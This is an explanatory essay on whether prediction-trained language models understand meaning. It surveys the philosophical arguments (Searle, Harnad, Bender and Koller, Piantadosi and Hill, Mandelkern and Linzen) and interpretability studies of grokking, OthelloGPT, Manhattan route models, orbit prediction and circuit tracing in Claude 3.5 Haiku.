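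This answer shows that the man hasn't become a Chinese speaker, but it leaves open whether some part of him understands Chinese, unless he must understand whatever any part of him understands. Searle's description of the Chinese system also assumes what is in dispute. A program that could discuss burned hamburgers with native speakers would have to keep track of much more than which squiggle comes next. But his opponents' main evidence that the system understands is that it gives good answers, and Searle's question was whether good answers are enough.

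Searle's argument isn't limited to text or prediction. He said that even a simulation of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, which he imagined as a system of water pipes, would not understand Chinese. He accepted that machines could think, since brains are machines, but he thought they did so through their physical causal powers and not by running a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates his narrow conclusion, that programming a digital computer can't produce real understanding, from the broader one that human minds are not computers. If the narrow conclusion is right, it applies to every language model, regardless of its training.

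### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad agreed that there was a problem but thought engineers could solve it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Learning it as a second language would be very hard, though people have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a language they already knew and their experience of the world. Learning it as a *first* language seems impossible. He thought that a program that only manipulates symbols is in that position, and that its symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning only for us.

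His solution was to attach some words to perception. A system would learn from its senses which features distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" would name the things with those features. If it had learned "stripes" in the same way, it could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without ever seeing one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) develops this point by arguing that a reader who already knows enough of the defining words can learn the rest from definitions.

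*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad criticised only AI built from explicit symbols and rules, whereas Searle also criticised neural networks. Harnad proposed using neural networks to learn the features that connect symbols to objects. A language model falls between his categories because it is a neural network but its only input is text.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, began with definitions. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) *Form* is anything one can observe of language, such as marks on a page. *Meaning* is a relation

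M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. So M contains pairs such as "Open the window!" and the wish that the listener open the window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Since intents are about windows and other things outside language, M connects language to something else.

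They then tell a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

At first the octopus manages well, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Later a bear attacks A, and she begs for advice on making a weapon from a few sticks. The octopus doesn't understand what she is talking about, and the bear eats her before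 she notices the deception. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language.
2. Text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn this relation.
3. Language models learn from text alone.
4. So they can't learn meaning.

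To support the second premise, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then asking it to run one. They admit that this is unfair to a model that has never seen a program's inputs and outputs, but that is their point, since anyone who knew what Java code means could do it. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

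That last condition seems mistaken. Nobody has to tell a model which lines are tests, because using them correctly lowers its loss. But this works for Java because its meaning, as they define it, is a relation between inputs and outputs, and programmers can write both down as text, which they can't do with a physical object such as a coconut.

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, however much text it had, because people always have new things to say. This prediction now looks wrong, since today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and suggest improvements to the catapult. Their success doesn't strictly refute it, because developers also train them on pictures, human ratings and the results of running code. But much of the advice presumably comes from text, given how much people have written about bears.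 The octopus had overheard only two people. If he had read every survival manual, he could have helped A, though he still couldn't have picked a coconut out of a row of objects.

### Parrots and shallow understanding

In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of the paper concerned other dangers, such as energy use and prejudices in training text, but "stochastic parrot" became a name for a system that strings words together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Bender still held in a 2025 book with Alex Hanna that such models "only manipulate the form of language".

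Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, quotes that line and calls the slogan an insult to people's intelligence. He thinks ChatGPT's users, then 800 million a week, could surely tell competent language from parroting. That is weak evidence, because people grew attached to ELIZA too. His better argument is that we should judge the models by how they use language, as we would judge his five-year-old, who uses it very well but can't diagram a sentence's grammar.

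Lupyan's reply is a good one if the slogan is about ability. But the slogan can also mean that nothing lies behind the words, which his reply doesn't address. If it means that models only recombine phrases, it is a claim about how they work, and is hard to reconcile with the internal world models researchers have since found in some networks.

In 2022, after a Google engineer had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA a person, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published *AI and the limits of language*. They argued that language models acquire some understanding, but only a shallow one, because most of what people know isn't in words. A system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, they wrote, even if it were trained until "the heat death of the universe".

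Browning and LeCun were objecting to how little language contains, not to prediction. LeCun wants to build systems that predict how a situation will develop instead of which word comes next. Their claim is largely about ability, so it implies that a system trained only on text will never learn to do some things. This is hard to check now that most leading models learn from more than text.

### Working back from the text

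Sutskever disagrees with the premise that text contains too little information. In a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in March 2023, he gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the criminal on the last page. To predict the next word, he argued, a reader must have followed the plot. In his view, text is a projection of the world, so a network that predicts it well enough must learn about the world that produced it.

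Bender and Koller also call the islanders' messages a projection, in their case of A's and B's intentions, but they think it hopeless to try to recover those intentions from the messages. Piantadosi and Hill are more optimistic in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that human concepts might be inferred from text because those concepts caused it, just as physicists could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them.

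They also cite a surprising result from the mathematics of changing systems. Take a pendulum, whose state at any moment consists of an angle and a speed. Suppose somebody records only the angle x(t). One reading doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving, but two readings a short time τ apart do:

(x(t), x(t − τ))

If you plot these pairs, you get a closed loop with the same basic shape as a plot of angle against speed. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that for a wide class of systems, enough delayed readings of a single quantity recover the geometry of the whole system. So a record can contain information about parts of a system that nobody measured.

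Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a learner could plausibly infer some properties of meaning from text, or at least that we can't easily guess what it could or couldn't work out. The weaker conclusion is safer, because pendulums follow fixed laws and writers make things up. The comparison also suggests a limit on what text can teach, since the loop shows how something swings but not whether it is a pendulum or an electrical circuit that oscillates in the same way. A model might similarly learn how coconuts, ropes and bears behave and affect each other, without the text fixing which objects the words stand for. Sutskever's argument therefore supports *understanding as having a model* more than *understanding as grasp of meaning*.

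It also doesn't show that any particular model has such an understanding. The murderer's name is one word in a long book and hardly affects the average loss, so a model can predict text very well overall and still be bad at naming murderers. A model might also name the right person because the murderer is usually the least likely suspect.

### Meaning as a role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill's main objection is to the premise that meaning depends on a link to things outside language. "Justice" is meaningful although there is no object to point at, and so is "perpetual motion machine," although no such machine could exist. People understood "the morning star" and "the evening star" before they knew that both refer to Venus.

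Even a postage stamp, which we can point at, has no essential appearance. Stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or consist only of a barcode. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. So the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this its conceptual role. A model that has learned these relations from text has learned much of the meaning, even if it has never seen a stamp.

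As evidence, Piantadosi and Hill cite studies of the lists of numbers, or vectors, by which networks represent words. The vectors for colour words in a model trained only on text are arranged partly as the colours are. Guillaume Lample and colleagues showed in 2017 that a program can even match words across two languages without a dictionary. It looks for a rotation W that turns the cloud of English vectors X to fit the cloud of French vectors Y as closely as possible:

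WX ≈ Y

If "dog" then lands next to "chien", "chien" is its translation. The method works because the two clouds have similar shapes, presumably since English and French speakers write about the same world. Bender and Koller had discussed related programs that translate whole sentences after training on separate texts in each language. They wrote that if these programs ever matched those trained on actual translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

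However, similar vectors don't quite capture conceptual role, which, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, has traditionally included knowing what follows from what and how concepts combine. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences and tend to have similar vectors, though one rules out the other. Piantadosi and Hill have other evidence, such as models' success on reasoning problems, but the earlier doubts about benchmarks apply to it too.

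They also grant that reference is one part of a word's role and that the octopus lacks this part for "coconut", so for them meaning comes in degrees. This is more convincing for "stamp" than for "coconut", but the missing part may be small. In 2021 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave large models a few examples linking words to things such as colours, and the models extended the links to new cases. This is much like what Harnad expected, that a few grounded words would give access to many others.

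### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference, but they think reference takes much less than Bender and Koller's argument suggests. Suppose some ants leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student named Luke texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke has done so even though all he knows about Peano comes from one mistaken article.

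Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. The view that such a history lets a speaker's words refer is called externalism, and comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam observed that he could use "elm" and "beech" to refer to different trees although he couldn't tell them apart, because he relied on people who could. A language model gets its words from the same community, so its training text has a history that ties it to the world and is more than bare form.

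Mandelkern and Linzen note that this does not quite contradict Bender and Koller. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can *learn* what words refer to, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words *do* refer. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though he couldn't recognise one. But if reference is this easy, it is weak evidence of understanding, since Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him.

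Critics reply that a word's history isn't enough. Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, in a passage quoted in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), adds the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark fails this condition. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models have no such intentions, so even a model's "and" is meaningless. Piantadosi and Hill think that large models probably do plan what they write in some implicit way, which would be a start toward having such intentions.

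Mandelkern and Linzen show that reference can't depend on intending to talk about whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. Merely intending to use a word as others do is a more modest requirement, but people disagree about what counts as having that intention. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that models' lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that their words refer, not to have proved that they do.

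### Pictures as well as words

The premise that models learn from text alone is no longer true of most leading systems, because developers also train them on pictures. They typically cut a picture into small patches, turn each patch into a vector, and feed the vectors into the same network as the text. The network then learns to predict words that suit the picture.

Bender and Koller agree that such data could teach a system meaning, to the extent that the data show what people intend. Harnad had proposed something similar. Searle would not be persuaded. When researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera, he answered that the man in the room would just get more symbols, without knowing which came from the camera.

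Text lacks shared attention between speaker and learner, which may matter more than its lack of pictures. Bender and Koller cite evidence that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was paying attention to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't show that language can't be learned another way, since language models learned to converse from text that wouldn't teach any child to talk.

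### What test scores can settle

Searle's argument and the argument from borrowed reference are purely about understanding as grasp of meaning, and benchmarks won't settle either one. Searle stipulates that the answers from the room are perfect, so no test score can count against him. Borrowed reference doesn't depend on scores either, because if a model got every question about Peano wrong, its answers would still be about Peano.

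The octopus argument's claim about what "coconut" means to the octopus is untestable in the same way, but its prediction that he will give himself away is about ability, as is most of what Browning and LeCun say. Sutskever, Piantadosi and Hill make claims about what networks represent, which researchers can check by looking inside them. Harnad asked for abilities that anyone can test, such as telling horses from donkeys, but those tests would not show whether a machine's words have meaning *for the machine*.

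### Mitchell and Krakauer's survey of the debate

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) surveyed these positions in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, published in PNAS. They cite a 2022 poll of natural language processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the result doesn't mean that half of them thought GPT-3 understood anything.

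Those who credit models with understanding point to their fluency, their scores on language benchmarks and their steady improvement with size. Sceptics reply that the models have no experience of what they write about. A model can use the word "tickle", for example, without ever having felt a tickle. They also suspect that people are too ready to see a mind behind fluent text, as happened with ELIZA.

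Mitchell and Krakauer show how a benchmark can mislead. One item argues that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The program must choose which statement fits the argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony." BERT did nearly as well as people on such items. Other researchers then found that words like "not" helped give away the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

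Mitchell and Krakauer argued that human understanding rests on concepts, which they described as mental models of things, situations and oneself that include what causes what. Such models let people predict, draw analogies, ask what would have happened otherwise, and test their ideas by intervening. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' movements with a complicated system of circles upon circles, but Newton explained them with a few laws and one cause, gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that the language models of the time largely lacked the abilities that come with concepts, though the biggest had shown "limited sparks" of them.

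Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether models might form such concepts from text, or whether enormous numbers of correlations might serve the same purpose. If correlations did, they also leave open whether it would still make sense to call them shortcuts. They suggest there may be several modes of understanding, suited to different problems. Large statistical models would do best where there is much recorded knowledge, and people where there is little data but a clear causal mechanism.

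The proposal rightly allows that a machine might understand in a way unlike ours. But it could make "understanding" too broad, because any system that predicts well enough might count as having its own mode of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer also suspect that, for models this large, any test may contain correlations that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. If so, passing tests would never be enough to show such understanding, so they call for methods that reveal how a system gets its answers.

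### Two definitions from 2026

Some later philosophical work tries to define understanding so that researchers can look for it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, begin with a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's unusual diagnosis. Telling her that the model multiplies matrices doesn't help, because it does that whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd. If she asks instead whether its pattern-matching follows the causes of the disease or only the wording of the symptoms, they argue, she is asking whether it understands, even if she doesn't use the word.

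But when we say that a person understands a subject, we ordinarily assume that their abilities in it have a common source. Somebody who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow it. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, but then completed one by pairing "out" with "soft". It correctly said no when asked whether those two words rhyme.

Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day, with each day's panel standing for a layer of the network. Each panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own, some expert and some foolish, and the last panel must give a single verdict. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal mechanisms that reflect how the subject really works, are correctly activated by the case,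 and control the answer. These mechanisms can differ from case to case and can include crude rules of thumb, as long as together they give reliable results.

If this is right, a mistake doesn't show that a model lacks a concept, because the sound mechanism may have been present but overridden by others. This weakens Mitchell's inference from odd errors to the absence of humanlike concepts. Success doesn't show that the model has the concept either, since a shortcut may have produced it. But defenders could explain away any failure by claiming that the sound mechanism was overridden. To make that claim fairly, they have to find the mechanism, and most of the evidence so far comes from fairly small models.

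Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, turns the idea of meaning as a role into a number. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.5. Treat these as the prices of shares that pay 1 if the claim is true. A trader who sells the model half a share of each receives 0.65 and has to pay out 0.5 whichever is true, so the trader is certain to gain 0.15. In general, the guaranteed profit is

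g = min Σ x(φ) · (w(φ) − q(φ))

Here q(φ) is the model's probability for statement φ, x(φ) is the number of shares the trader buys (negative for selling), and w(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if not. The minimum is over all logically possible combinations of true and false. Shares bought and sold may total at most one. A model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader who uses at most k related statements can guarantee a profit above ε. Checking every possible bet is computationally intractable, so people and machines can be coherent only to a degree.

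Dragonevskiy also proves that next-token prediction can itself cause incoherence. Suppose two authors each write half of a library, and the first asserts a claim that the second denies. If the first wrote 80% of the formal texts and the second wrote 80% of the informal ones, the best possible predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in formal writing and 0.2 in informal writing. These probabilities correctly forecast the text, but a user who asks the same question in both styles gets contradictory answers. More text of the same kind doesn't help, because the loss never compares the answers across styles.

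In tests of models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, a trader could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per share by exploiting negations or differences in how a question was worded. Training against a simulated trader cut the profits from negation about a hundredfold, but half of these runs ended in uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded realistic confidence. The largest model sometimes looked coherent only because it was almost certain of everything. The training didn't reduce factual errors, and Dragonevskiy regards coherence as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. Coherence isn't sufficient for understanding meaning either, because the bets depend only on how statements relate to each other, and the octopus could learn those relations from the cable.

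## What researchers found inside prediction-trained networks, 2022 to 2026

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) described a machine that could chat for an hour as sensibly as a person and still have "the intelligence of a toaster". If such a machine is possible, good conversation can't by itself show understanding, and we must also ask how a system produces its replies. Since 2022, researchers have partly answered that question for some prediction-trained networks by looking inside them.

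### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. The list would be finite because people can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence to a machine that stores the list, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new line from the person, it searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

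The machine always replies sensibly, but if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He didn't require the process to be humanlike, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently.

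*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. This is hard to argue because Block stipulated that all the machine's replies are sensible. A more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10^15 of them make sense, a conversation of 100 sentences could still go in 10^1500 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. One could change the definition to exclude machines that rely on such enormous lists, but it would then refer to what happens inside the machine, as he said it should.

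### Why a language model isn't such a table

For real systems, the objection about size is decisive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 20 tokens is

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94

Developers train large models on something like 10^13 tokens of text, which can contain at most about 10^13 different 20-token sequences, one for each starting point. There are about 10^94 possible sequences of that length. Most are gibberish, but about 10^30 are grammatical sentences, and the training text could contain only about one in 10^17 of those. A model that responds sensibly to new sentences can't be looking them up.

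The counting argument rules out a complete table of replies, but a network might still have memorised many fragments and interpolate between them, answering a new sentence with something between the replies that suit similar sentences. Probably nobody has written "my aunt in Tromsø burned the paella" before, but people have written plenty about relatives who burned dinner. Block saw this possibility too, and thought a machine that only had to converse as well as most people might manage with a smaller table "plus a bag of tricks".

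### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but they come without labels. To find out what the activations represent, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program that works out some fact from them, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so if it succeeds, the information must be there in an easily readable form. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it may compute part of the answer itself.

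Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an *intervention*. They change the activations so that the probe would read, say, a black disc where there was a white one, and let the network continue. If its output now fits the altered board, the network was using that representation.

### Addition by rotation

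In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give one of the most complete accounts of a trained network. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested the network on the rest.

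The network first became something like Block's table, soon getting all the training pairs right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement *grokking*.

By then the network was turning each number into an angle. One can picture a clock face with 113 hours, where adding means moving the hand further round and the remainder takes care of itself. For numbers a and b and each possible answer c, the network in effect calculates

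cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for several whole numbers k, and adds up the results. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one k, some wrong answers would come very close. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, but for k = 35 the same answer gets −0.99. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

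Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the network. Its loss fell by 70% when they kept only the parts of its output scores belonging to those five values. Removing the corresponding directions from its last internal layer made it do worse than uniform guessing.

They also found that the rotation method had developed gradually, from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while test accuracy stayed low. Accuracy then jumped as training removed the memorised answers. This happened because of weight decay, a common addition to training that constantly pushes weights towards zero, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks in this experiment never did more than memorise.

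This is a counterexample to the idea that a network trained to predict can only store and blend examples. But training a network to predict does not guarantee that it will learn a rule, since the memorised table predicted the training pairs just as well. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also cites evidence that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

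Networks also learn to multiply in this remainder arithmetic, but for some time their method looked like a jumble of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the jumble came from analyzing the network with the wrong mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition of exponents, as people once did with logarithm tables. With division by 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3. The remainder is 2 for 3² and 6 for 3³, so 2 × 6 becomes 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5, as 12 does. With a tool suited to exponents, the researchers found a few clean frequencies again. So researchers who find no orderly method in a network may be looking for it in the wrong form.

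### A board that nobody described to the network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens for squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". The data included no description of the board, the discs' colours or the two players' turns.

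The network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing all the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on test games was 0.02%.

The researchers then trained nonlinear probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The best were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. Next, the researchers changed the network's activations so that one disc appeared to have the other colour, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors. Without the intervention, the average would have been 2.68, because the network would have kept predicting moves for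 the original board. The intervention also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors.

Melanie Mitchell was at first unimpressed. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she explains that a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to work out the board from a record of the moves, so the probe might be doing this rather than the network. Linear probes can't do that, and the ones Li and colleagues tried were wrong more than 20% of the time.

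Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, made linear probes work by changing the labels from "black", "white" or "empty" to "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.5%, because the network represented the board from the point of view of the player to move. They could then flip a disc in the network's representation by adding a single list of numbers to the activations, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

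### Local rules

Finding a board in the network left open how the network keeps it up to date. In 2024, students in a training programme run by Neel Nanda, who had worked on both the addition and the Othello networks, published the post "OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics". Mitchell describes two of the rules they found in single units of the network. Under one, roughly, if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should count as "yours". Another marks B4 as empty if its token doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves. Such rules are sometimes wrong or contradict each other, but many of them together nearly always give the right board.

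A person would probably apply one rule for trapping discs anywhere on the board, but nobody seems to have found such a rule in the network. Mitchell compares the network's method to Ptolemy's astronomy, with its circles upon circles. She adds that the network's knowledge wouldn't carry over to a 10 by 10 board. That is probably true, but the network has no tokens for the extra squares, so a larger board would be an odd test of it.

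Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had already noticed that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its full internal board became correct. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler method may be enough. However, altering the internal board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use several methods at once.

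These findings are more compatible than the slogans "world model" and "bag of heuristics" suggest. The network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, but it updates the representation using many local rules.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why legal moves are weak evidence of a good internal model. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and a thousand rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A better test compares longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model with a coherent picture of the game should allow the same continuations after both.

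They applied this test to Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections. They trained one transformer on shortest routes and another on random walks. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Nearly all its turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

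But when two routes had led to the same intersection, this model mostly failed to treat them as equivalent. Vafa and colleagues also drew a street map from the random-wandering model's directions. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan.

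They then forced detours on the models. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one. These are the shares of trips that still followed real streets to the destination:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

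People usually cite the top row, which shows that a model can predict almost perfectly and still be almost unable to recover from a wrong turn. The bottom row is just as important. Shortest routes contain no examples of drivers who have strayed from the best route, while random wanderings contain many. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games coped with forced moves almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. The model trained on random wanderings also shows that a system can navigate well even though no coherent map fits its directions.

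Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles that gave enough information. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues could be true.

### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns that force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

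Instead of probing the network, they trained it a little further on a new task and looked at how it filled the gaps. The task was to give the force on a planet at each point of its orbit, with 1% of the true forces as examples. Somebody who knew Newton's law would need very few examples, but the network's answers were poor. Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. The right formula is

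F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part.

The test was harder than it sounds. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but heavy and light planets follow almost the same path round a sun, so an orbit reveals very little about mass. The orbit does show the direction of the force and how it weakens with distance, though, and the network didn't reliably get those right either.

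Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and giving each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were close together, and it never fully learned this. A linear probe on the token representations recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A network that represents position so imprecisely can hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on their square.

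Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened the stretch of the past that the network could use. With a long record of positions, it can fit a curve through them and continue the curve. With only the last two positions, a short time Δt apart, it needs something like

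next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)²

and the acceleration comes from the force. Under this restriction, Liu and colleagues found representations of Newton's force inside the network.

This is good evidence that training by prediction doesn't rule out learning the law. It is weaker evidence that a network would find an unknown law, because the experimenters knew which law they wanted when they chose the restrictions. However, the restrictions were quite general. They were based only on the assumptions that nearby places are similar and that the immediate past is enough to determine what comes next, with nothing specific to gravity.

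### Maps, rhymes and sums in language models

Networks trained on one game or one city are easy to study but quite unlike a chatbot. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures and artworks through the models and trained linear probes to predict locations and dates from the activations. They then tested the probes on names left out of the training. For the largest model, the probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and about 84% of the variation in the dates of historical figures, but only about 46% of the variation in the coordinates of places within New York City.

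People tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so a rough map can arise from simple statistics about which names occur near each other. For this reason, Mitchell puts such findings among the simpler kinds of model in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A map drawn from statistics can still be accurate, so the findings shouldn't be dismissed on that ground. But the Manhattan taxi models show that a system may be unable to find its way even when a position can be read from its activations.

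In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular outputs. A single unit in such a network often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's internal steps using millions of "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They followed which features activated which others and checked the result by altering activity inside the original model.

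Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So it had used the intermediate step of identifying the state, without writing it down. They also found a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, which looks like plain association and also contributed to the answer.

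Another prompt gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore choose a later word first and write towards it. Piantadosi and Hill had guessed in 2022 that large models do some implicit planning, and this result is a direct example.

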